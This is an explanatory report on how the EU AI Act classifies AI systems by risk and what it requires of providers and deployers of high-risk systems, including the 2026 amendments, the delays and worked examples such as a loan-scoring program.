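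| Transparency duties | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | Also marking of AI-generated content | The same, with four extra months for older systems to add the marking |
| General-purpose models | No rules | Duties for all, and more for the most capable | The same, with wider powers for the EU's AI Office |
| Start of high-risk duties | Two years after the law's entry into force | August 2026 and August 2027 | December 2027 and August 2028 |

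### Banned uses

The Commission's draft proposed banning subliminal manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm, the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by police in public places. By 2024 legislators had doubled the list to eight. They extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and added bans on using only a profile of a person to predict whether they will commit a crime, scraping photographs indiscriminately to build face recognition databases, inferring people's emotions at work or school, and using biometric data to deduce traits such as religion or sexual orientation. The bans have applied since February 2025.

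Several of the banned practices have exceptions. Police may use live face recognition to look for a kidnapped child or prevent a terrorist attack, and an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Even in the highest risk category, then, classification depends on a system's purpose as well as what it does.

The 2026 amendments added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI that generates or alters realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The main target was "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, counts the two bans as one, for a total of nine banned practices.

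A provider breaks the new bans if its system's purpose is to make such material. It also breaks them if users of its general image generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the forbidden purpose. Two companies could sell almost the same image generator, one legally and one illegally, depending on how well each blocks misuse. The new bans therefore partly require providers to manage risk, and regulators will have to decide which safeguards are adequate, much as they would for a system the Act allows.

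### Safety components of regulated products

The Act allows high-risk systems but subjects them to its main requirements, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

One way an AI system can be high-risk is through the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. AI that helps to guide a surgical robot would normally meet both conditions, but AI in a product that needs no outside assessment would not. Most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in cars, aircraft and ships, and the EU is to write equivalent requirements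 into the laws on those products.

According to the European Union, the 2024 definition of "safety component" used in this route was unclear enough to include systems that posed no particular danger. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

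A lift might have two AI programs. One notices a person in the doorway and keeps the door open, so it is a safety component. The other predicts which floors will be busy and sends the lift there to shorten the wait. It would also be a safety component if a fault in it could move the lift while the doors were open. An engineer can usually tell whether a fault could do that, which makes the new test an improvement on the old one.

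The amendments also moved machinery to the group of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery makers had complained about following two overlapping laws, and they will now mostly follow one. Workers near the machines could be less protected if the new requirements turn out weaker than the Act's.

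### The uses listed in Annex III

A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the list of uses within each area is exhaustive, so a system is not high-risk merely because a school or a police force uses it. In education, for example, the list includes AI that decides who gets a place, marks students' work or monitors exams for cheating, but not software that draws up the timetable. In biometrics, it includes identifying people at a distance but not verifying that people are who they claim to be.

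All eight areas were in the 2021 draft. Most later additions were individual uses, such as setting the price of life and health insurance, trying to influence how people vote, and recognising emotions where the Act doesn't ban it. The Commission can add uses without new legislation if they fall within the eight areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add a use outside those areas.

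### The Article 6(3) exemption

In the draft, every system on the Annex III list was high-risk, so a university's program for finding duplicate application forms might have had to meet the same requirements as a program that chose which applicants to admit. Legislators added Article 6(3) during the negotiations, which lets a provider show that a system on the list is not high-risk.

1. The provider checks that the system's intended use is on the Annex III list. A system that is not on the list needs no exemption from it.
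2. The provider asks whether the system profiles people. If it does, it is high-risk and the exercise ends there.
3. If it does not, the provider asks whether the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The Act ties this to four limited kinds of task, any one of which can support the exemption.
4. A provider that relies on the exemption writes down its assessment before release and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

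A university admissions office could use AI for all four kinds of task:

- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by course or finding duplicates.
- Improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as tidying the language of a tutor's written feedback.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, such as checking whether one tutor's marks have drifted from that tutor's usual standard. The system must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
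- Preparing for an assessment, such as translating a foreign certificate before an admissions officer reads it.

Suppose the office also buys a program that predicts how likely each applicant is to drop out. The exemption does not cover this program, because it profiles the applicants. This is true even if the provider calls the program's work preparation, since an officer still reads every file and makes the decision. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, health, behaviour or performance at work.

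There are good reasons for such an absolute rule. An officer who receives a translated certificate still has to judge the applicant, whereas a dropout score is already a judgement, and an officer who sees a poor score may read the rest of the file less generously. Providers also decide for themselves whether they qualify, and it is easier for an authority to check whether a program scores people than to check how much the scores influence staff. The draft guidelines are similarly strict about human supervision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they make clear that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose.

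The rule will cover some fairly harmless tools. For example, a learning app that uses a pupil's quiz results to choose the next exercise may well count as profiling because it evaluates the pupil's performance, even though the worst likely result is an exercise that is too easy.

Self-assessment is the weak point of the exemption, and the 2026 amendments made it a little harder for outsiders to check. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the amending law, would have abolished registration for exempt systems. Parliament and the Council kept registration but deleted two items from the form. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows that providers no longer have to summarise why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where it is available. A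 campaign group can still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not the provider's reasons, and only an authority can demand the full assessment. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, it can fine the provider.

### Transparency duties and everything else

For some systems, the Act imposes only a duty to inform people. Providers have to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of image, sound, video and text generators have to mark the output in a way that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake has to disclose that it is artificial, though the duty is lighter for art and satire. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

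The Commission draws the Act's risk classes as a pyramid, with banned uses at the top, then high-risk systems, then systems with transparency duties. A system can belong to two layers, so the pyramid is slightly misleading. An emotion recognition system, for instance, is high-risk, and its deployer must also tell people that it is running.

Most AI systems fall outside these classes, and the Act imposes very few duties on their providers. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the 2026 amendments softened this duty. Otherwise, a company that makes a spam filter or a video game only has to follow ordinary laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights.

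### How many systems are high-risk

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that between 5% and 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. The estimate mattered politically because it supported the claim that the law would leave most of the industry alone.

The German initiative appliedAI tested the draft rules on 106 AI systems that companies used in functions such as marketing, production and human resources. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), it classed 18% of them as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, which is above the Commission's range even at the low end. The unclear cases came mainly from critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

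The sample was not random, so the 18% is poor evidence of how much AI is high-risk in general. A sample with more human resources systems, for example, would contain more high-risk ones. The 40% is more troubling because the people who classified the systems had studied the law and had time to think about each one, which is more than a small software firm can usually manage. A firm that cannot classify its product must either pay to meet requirements that may not apply or risk a penalty.

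The law has changed since then. Article 6(3) should exempt many minor office tools from the high-risk class, and the new definition of a safety component addresses one area that appliedAI found unclear. But the exemption also introduced new terms that are open to dispute, such as "narrow procedural task".

Guidelines with worked examples were supposed to settle many of these cases. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish them, but it issued only drafts, on 19 May. According to the law firm Arendt, the consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the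 Act. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, are still likely to start from the guidelines.

### A separate ranking for general-purpose models

Sorting by use is awkward for general-purpose models, since one customer may build a model into a game and another may build it into a system for marking exams. The 2021 draft had no rules for such models. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on them during the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities" and AI systems according to their risks.

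A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. Its provider must document it, give the companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could do large-scale damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Their providers must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and attack, and evaluate them, including through adversarial testing.

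The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, known as floating-point operations. Engineers often estimate this number with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same data would take about 1.08 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, though few users would notice much difference between the two models.

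Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risks. A provider whose model crosses it, or will cross it, has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before training begins, when the model's abilities are still unknown.

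A code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The provider must assign four jobs: overseeing the risk, owning it (managing it day to day), supporting and monitoring those who own it, and giving assurance that the arrangement works. It must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. Much of this is enterprise risk management, as in the Singapore and NIST frameworks.

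The code is voluntary and carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, a European technical standard whose followers are presumed compliant. The European Parliament reported that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its full powers of investigation and enforcement only on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This early step gives little indication of how the Commission will act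 when a provider refuses to make a change.

The amending law also put the AI Office in charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise AI in some of the most sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect company premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. This avoids having 27 national regulators examine the same chatbot, but it gives one office a lot of work. Parliament and the Council evidently saw the problem, since they required in the law that the office have adequate resources.

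### The delay to the high-risk rules

The amendments postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the requirements for Annex III uses were due to apply.

The Commission had proposed a more open-ended delay. The duties would have begun some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the two dates now in the law. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, so companies at least know when they have to be ready.

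The main argument for delaying the high-risk rules was that the technical standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules would have begun, and the rest are still in development. Without standards, each company has to work out what the Act's requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, mean for its own product. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities and inspection arrangements the Act relies on. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason.

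Few of those who had lobbied over the deal were happy with it. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, called it a weakening of the Act, while the technology associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity, according to AI Law Wiki. Uuk reported that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement in November 2026.

Critics of the delay have a reasonable case. Standards help companies comply but are not required, so a company could have started from the text of the Act. People scored by these systems for loans or university places must now wait another sixteen months for protections that Parliament and the Council had already agreed. The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time, because they spent money that their competitors saved.

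Delaying the high-risk rules seems easier to defend for products than for most Annex III uses. An outside body often has to assess a medical device, and a national authority must first approve that body. For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own system, so a shortage of approved bodies delays fewer of these systems, although missing standards affect both groups.

The exemption for systems already on the market may matter more than the dates. A system that is on the market before the rules begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly. The amending law makes clear that this exemption covers the whole type and model, not just the copies already sold. A company that sells one copy of an exam-marking system in November 2027 could therefore go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must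 still comply by 2 August 2030, which would cover a state school but probably not a private one.

Software changes often, so most systems may soon lose this protection, depending on which changes count as significant. Until then, the rule gives companies a reason to release a product early and then avoid redesigning it, even if a new design would treat people more fairly.

### Similar uses in different classes

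Fixed lists inevitably separate some similar uses. A call centre breaks a ban if it uses software to infer emotions from its employees' voices, but using the same software on customers is high-risk and legal. Pricing life and health insurance with AI is on the Annex III list, but pricing car insurance is not, although a high premium can stop somebody from driving to work. The compute threshold for general-purpose models also separates models of nearly equal size.

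Sometimes there is a good reason for the difference. An employee can't leave a job as easily as a customer can hang up, so the call centre's two uses differ more than the software does. The difference in the insurance example is harder to justify by the size of the harm alone, since a few people will suffer more from losing the use of a car than from paying somewhat more for life insurance.

Any threshold will produce cases like these. The usual alternative is to classify each system individually, which would be more accurate if whoever did it were competent and honest, but this would often be the company itself. The online shop in Singapore's example could rate the same recommendation software low-risk or high-risk depending on how it defined harm. A provider in the EU can't do this with a system that scores exam papers, and a small firm can read the list without hiring a risk analyst. These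 are advantages, though the appliedAI results suggest that the lists were less clear in practice than they looked.

The more serious consequence of sharp boundaries is that duties drop abruptly outside the high-risk class. A provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and arrange human oversight, but a provider just outside the class may have to do none of this under the Act. The Commission could reduce this gap by adding related uses to Annex III as problems emerge. It could also encourage providers outside the class to adopt some of the requirements voluntarily, although that would have the same weakness as Singapore's voluntary approach.

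### Evidence and benefits

The legal scholar Martin Ebers supports risk-based regulation but makes the more basic objection that the Act isn't a proper example of it. He argues that its risk classes are based on little evidence and don't account for the benefits of AI.

Ebers points out that the Commission admitted in 2021 that solid data on harms from AI were scarce. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations, which included closed questions with suggested answers, and sometimes departed from what most respondents wanted. Parliament and the Council then added bans and high-risk uses with little or no explanation. Ebers regards both the result and the compute threshold as political compromises. According to Ebers, France and Germany lobbied for a threshold high enough to spare the European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

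The history is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the lists are wrong. A regulator that acts in advance will always have little evidence about a new technology. Many entries can also be justified without a survey. Losing a university place or a welfare payment because of a software error, for example, is serious however often it happens.

The thin evidence does support a duty to revise the lists as better evidence arrives. The Act provides for regular reviews, and the Commission can change the Annex III uses, the conditions of the exemption and the compute threshold without a new law. Parliament and the Council can also respond to experience, as they did when they banned nudification apps after the apps had spread. So far, evidence has more visibly led lawmakers to add restrictions than to remove them. The 2026 amendments added bans and narrowed a definition, but they removed no use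 from Annex III.

Ebers compares the Act's treatment of benefits with EU law on medical devices, which lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. Suppose an opaque program detects tumours more accurately than one whose reasoning a doctor can follow. Under the medical device rules, the manufacturer can argue that the greater accuracy justifies the loss of transparency. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act, which the manufacturer must also satisfy, allows the same justification.

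Legislators did consider benefits to some extent when they drew up the classes. They allowed high-risk uses because they expected them to be worth having, and they exempted medical and safety purposes from the ban on emotion recognition. The Commission must also consider the likely benefits of a use before adding it to Annex III. Ebers acknowledges this requirement but wants benefits to be a separate test, weighed against the risks, instead of one factor in a list.

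The requirements leave some room to weigh an individual system's benefits. They call for "sufficient" transparency and "appropriate" accuracy, so a regulator could accept a more opaque tumour detector if doctors could still interpret and check its results. Interpreting these words in light of a system's benefits would address much of Ebers's complaint without another amendment. It would also give providers of weak products a new excuse, unless the regulator made them prove the benefit as carefully as medical device manufacturers must.

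## What the EU AI Act requires of developers of high-risk systems

The provider of a high-risk system must do most of its compliance work before the first sale. Suppose a company develops a program that scores loan applicants and sells it to banks. Credit scoring is on the Annex III list and involves profiling, so the program is high-risk. From December 2027, the company will have to manage the program's risks and data, document it, check that it complies with the law, and make sure people can supervise it. After the sale, the company must monitor how the program performs at the banks.

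### The risk management cycle

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, a page of its online guide to the Act. The process has four steps, which the provider repeats:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
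2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, including those from misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee.
3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in data from the system's use after release.
4. Adopt measures to deal with the risks.

Even if banks use the loan program as intended, it might reject reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups. A foreseeable misuse is that busy staff treat the score as the decision, although the instructions describe it as one factor among several. After release, a recession might make the program's predictions less accurate.

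The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. It must then control the risks it can't remove, inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. Product safety law has long used the same order, so a saw needs a guard as well as a warning label. The loan company can't just mention a bias in the manual if it could have removed the bias through design. Article 9 doesn't limit the cost of a feasible improvement, but it calls for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures, which a provider could cite against very expensive ones.

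The provider has to test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. This prevents a company from running the tests first and then choosing a pass mark that its product happens to meet. The loan company might decide that the program may reject at most 5% of past borrowers who repaid, and that this rate may differ between ethnic groups by at most two percentage points. Whether the test can detect such a difference depends on the number of people in each group:

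margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the error rate and n is the number of people tested. If the test data include 200 minority borrowers who repaid, and the program rejects ten of them, the error rate is 5% with a margin of about three percentage points. The company could therefore miss a difference larger than its own limit. It would need about 1,800 such borrowers to reduce the margin to one point. Article 9 lets the provider choose the metric, threshold and sample size, as long as they suit the system's purpose.

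The Commission's 2021 draft had much the same risk management cycle. The final version specifies risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, but covers only those that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The loan company must deal with biased scores, but probably not with bank branches that close because software now does their work. Legislators removed the draft's requirement that providers tell deployers about every residual risk, although Article 13 still requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may create risks.

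### Who decides what risk is acceptable

After these measures, the residual risk of each hazard and of the system as a whole must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgement or by what criteria. In practice the provider makes it first, and for most uses listed in Annex III no outsider reviews it before release.

On this point the Act is closer to Singapore's framework than its reputation suggests, since under both the company decides how much risk is tolerable. But under the Act, the provider must consider risks to other people's health, safety and rights, whatever its own corporate values. A national authority can also reject the provider's judgement later, order changes and impose a fine.

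To overrule the loan company, an authority would still have to explain why, say, a four-point gap between ethnic groups was too large. EU discrimination law would help, because a provider can't treat unlawful discrimination as an acceptable risk. But that law sets no numerical limit either. It allows a neutral practice that disadvantages one group if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and the company would argue that avoiding bad loans is such an aim. The first companies to go through this process will have to decide for themselves how large a gap is acceptable, perhaps with the help of a technical standard.

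### From error-free data to good enough data

Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train, validate and test its system. The 2021 draft required these data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No provider could have met this requirement literally. A bank's records, for example, contain misspelt names and wrong incomes, and no collection of past loans includes every kind of borrower. Under the final Act, the data must still be relevant but only "sufficiently representative", and the provider has to make them as accurate and complete as it can for what the system is meant to do.

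The change makes the duty possible to meet but harder to enforce. Under the draft, an authority could have treated any error as a breach. Now it must show that the provider could have done better, so it needs some idea of what a competent provider would have done. A lender with few borrowers from a minority might argue that it used the best data available. The authority could respond by relying on the word "sufficiently", because the best available data may still be too poor for the purpose.

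Article 10 also requires the provider to know where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. The provider must record how it labelled and cleaned the data, state its assumptions about what they measure, and look for gaps. It must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take appropriate measures against any it finds. The data must suit the place and setting in which deployers will use the system, so records from Swedish borrowers may be a poor basis for scoring Romanian borrowers.

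Much of Article 10 resembles the five data practices in Singapore's framework. The main difference is that Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias, whereas PDPC only recommends it. Neither Article 10 nor Singapore's framework sets a maximum difference in results between groups.

### Using sensitive data to detect bias

A company can't compare error rates between ethnic groups unless it knows, or can estimate, who belongs to which group. The GDPR prohibits companies from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and several other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

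The 2026 amendments moved the rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union reasoned that deployers can also introduce bias, and that a system outside the high-risk class can still exclude people, for example when an authority uses it to assess permit applications. The rule already applies, so the loan company can use it to test for bias now instead of waiting until December 2027.

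Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises the safeguards, which are strict. A company must first consider whether other data would do, including synthetic data, which imitate real records without describing real people. If it needs the sensitive data, it must replace names with codes where possible, restrict access, limit sharing and delete the data in good time. The update notes that the wider permission creates no new duty to look for bias. Article 10 already requires providers of high-risk systems to do so, but a company whose systems are not high-risk can decide not to.

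That seems a reasonable compromise for small, harmless systems. It is less satisfactory for a program that falls just outside the high-risk class and affects many people, because its provider may prefer not to record a bias it would then be expected to fix. But hackers can steal each new collection of data on ethnicity or health, and a later manager can misuse it, so it makes sense to limit the permission to cases of strict necessity.

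### Documentation, logs and instructions

Under Article 11, the provider must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. It covers the system's purpose, design choices, data, tests, oversight measures and risk management. Authorities can demand to see it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The system's customers and the people it scores have no general right to read the documentation.

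Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that someone investigating a bad decision can reconstruct what happened. The rules are most specific for systems that identify people at a distance, which must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, a minimum that was not in the draft. Six months may be too short for a rejected borrower who only later hears that others had the same experience.

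Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. A bank using a credit-scoring system, for example, should be able to understand the scores well enough to use them properly. The instructions are written for the bank, not its customers, whose rights to an explanation come from other provisions.

### Human oversight

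Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The provider must also make them aware of automation bias, which is also a concern for IMDA. For most systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from this two-person rule if it is disproportionate under the law.

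The draft called for supervisors to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limits. The final version calls for them to properly understand the relevant ones, which is more realistic for software that even its developers can't fully explain.

The Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider can build a button that lets a loan officer reject a score, but it doesn't control how many files the officer has to read in an hour. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is sensible, but it lets each side blame the other. If officers at a bank approve every score within seconds, the provider can blame the bank for giving them too little time, while the bank can argue that the scores were too hard to interpret.

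### Accuracy and quality management

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. It must protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data to change the model's behaviour. If the system keeps learning, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, which Singapore's framework calls reinforcement bias.

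Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures that make compliance part of the company's routine. These procedures cover design, testing, data, suppliers, records, incident reports and the responsibilities of managers and staff. This is the part of the Act most similar to enterprise risk management, but the Act requires providers to show their procedures to authorities on request.

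The 2026 amendments made some of this work easier for smaller firms. All small and medium-sized companies can now use the simplified quality management that the 2024 Act reserved for firms with fewer than ten employees. According to Orrick, firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets also get more proportionate expectations and shorter documentation templates. The relief is understandable, since a small firm can't afford a compliance department, but it depends on the size of the company rather than the number of people its system affects, so a firm with 40 employees can qualify even if its program scores a million people.

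### Who checks the system before release

Before release, the system has to go through a conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43 the type of system determines who carries out the check:

| System | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system on the Annex III list whose provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider prefers |
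| Biometric system on the Annex III list where standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | An outside body |
| Any other system on the Annex III list | The provider |
| Regulated product, or a safety component of one | Whoever the law on that product requires, often an outside body |

The loan company therefore assesses its own compliance. It verifies that its quality management meets Article 17, checks its documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the program as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. If the program later changes substantially, the company must repeat the assessment.

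The maker of an AI system for a medical device will often need an outside inspection by what EU law calls a notified body, usually a private company that a national authority has approved to inspect products. According to the European Union, manufacturers of products with high-risk AI can still rely on harmonised standards instead if product law allows it. Toy makers, for example, have that option.

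In 2021 the Commission gave two main reasons for letting providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. AI was moving fast and few people yet knew how to audit it, and the existing inspection bodies had experience in product safety, which involves different risks. The Commission thought internal checks combined with strong enforcement afterwards would be a reasonable start. The final Act also treats this as an initial phase, and lets the Commission extend outside assessment to more Annex III systems without new legislation.

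The objection is that enforcement after release works worst for these systems. When a lift falls, the failure is obvious and investigators can examine the cable. A rejected borrower sees only one bank's letter and can't tell whether the program treats a whole group unfairly. Only the provider can easily find out before release, and a bad result would delay its sales. Stricter checks in advance would be most useful where harm is hardest to see later, but the Act more often requires them for products that can injure people.

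Outside inspection can also fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone even though the German inspection body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the inspector, which gives the inspector a reason to be lenient. An inspector who understands pressure valves may not be much better than the loan company at judging whether a system discriminates.

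The Commission's argument about expertise was stronger in 2021 than it will be in December 2027. Specialist firms now test AI systems, and Singapore found 16 of them for its 2025 pilot. The Commission could begin with inspections for a few uses where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, such as welfare payments and credit. Some providers would have to wait for an inspector, but the delay seems acceptable if an inspector who knows the field is available.

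### The fundamental rights impact assessment

A provider can't foresee everything a deployer will do with its system. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The 2021 draft did not include this duty. The European Parliament pressed for it during the negotiations, but the final version applies to fewer deployers than Parliament wanted.

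Public bodies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for every use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure, as must private organisations that provide public services, such as education, health care or social housing. Any organisation, public or private, that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also carry one out. Most private employers do not have to, even if they use a high-risk system to monitor or dismiss staff. Deployers of systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product are also exempt.

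A bank that buys the loan program would have to describe how it will use the scores and how often, which groups of people they will affect, and what harm those people might suffer. It would also have to explain how its staff will supervise the program and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how customers can complain. It can reuse relevant parts of an earlier assessment or of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires. It would then have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment if the facts change.

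Article 27 is the Act's closest equivalent to NEPA's environmental impact statements, though it gives the public only a small role. The deployer doesn't have to consult the people affected, and a bank doesn't have to publish its assessment. Public authorities must enter a summary of the findings in the EU database, except for uses in policing, migration and border control. Deployers, unlike providers, also don't have to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a bank that has honestly described a serious risk and planned for it could still deploy the system.

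The assessment may still be useful because it makes a bank think about its own customers before it signs a contract. For example, a bank in a region with many seasonal workers may notice that the program penalises irregular income, which a provider in another country could easily miss.

### Registration, monitoring and incidents

Article 49 requires the provider of an Annex III system to register it in the EU database before release. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. A journalist could use the database to find out which company developed a welfare agency's software, but not to find every private bank that uses a particular program to assess loan applications. Systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally instead, and Article 49 does not require registration of high-risk products such as medical devices.

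Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life after release. The provider uses this data in the third step of the risk management cycle. The loan company will need the banks' cooperation, because only the banks know who has repaid. If the company finds that its program breaches the Act, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the program.

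Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. These include a death, serious harm to somebody's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days if somebody died and 2 days if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. The draft Act allowed 15 days in every case.

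These deadlines suit sudden events better than gradual ones. A hospital knows the day a patient died, but a bias in loan decisions may show only after someone compares thousands of cases. Providers could delay a report for a long time by analysing their data slowly. Good post-market monitoring would prevent this, so authorities will probably learn more from a company's monitoring plan than from the number of incidents it reports.

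### Fines

National authorities impose most of the fines, within limits set in Article 99. A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are €7.5 million or 1% for supplying false or misleading information to an authority, and €35 million or 7% for breaking one of the Act's bans.

The draft set the same maximum fine for poor data governance as for a banned practice, at €30 million or 6% of turnover, whichever was higher. The final Act sets the same lower maximum for it as for breaches of other high-risk duties. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, this cut the maximum fine for breaching Article 10 from €120 million to €60 million. Small firms face the lower of the two limits instead of the higher, so one with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000. The 2026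 amendments also gave somewhat larger firms tailored limits.

The 2024 Act does not list breaches of Article 27, such as a bank skipping its fundamental rights impact assessment, among those that can attract the 3% fine. Each country must instead set a penalty in its own law, and the fine could be large or small.

### The first harmonised standard

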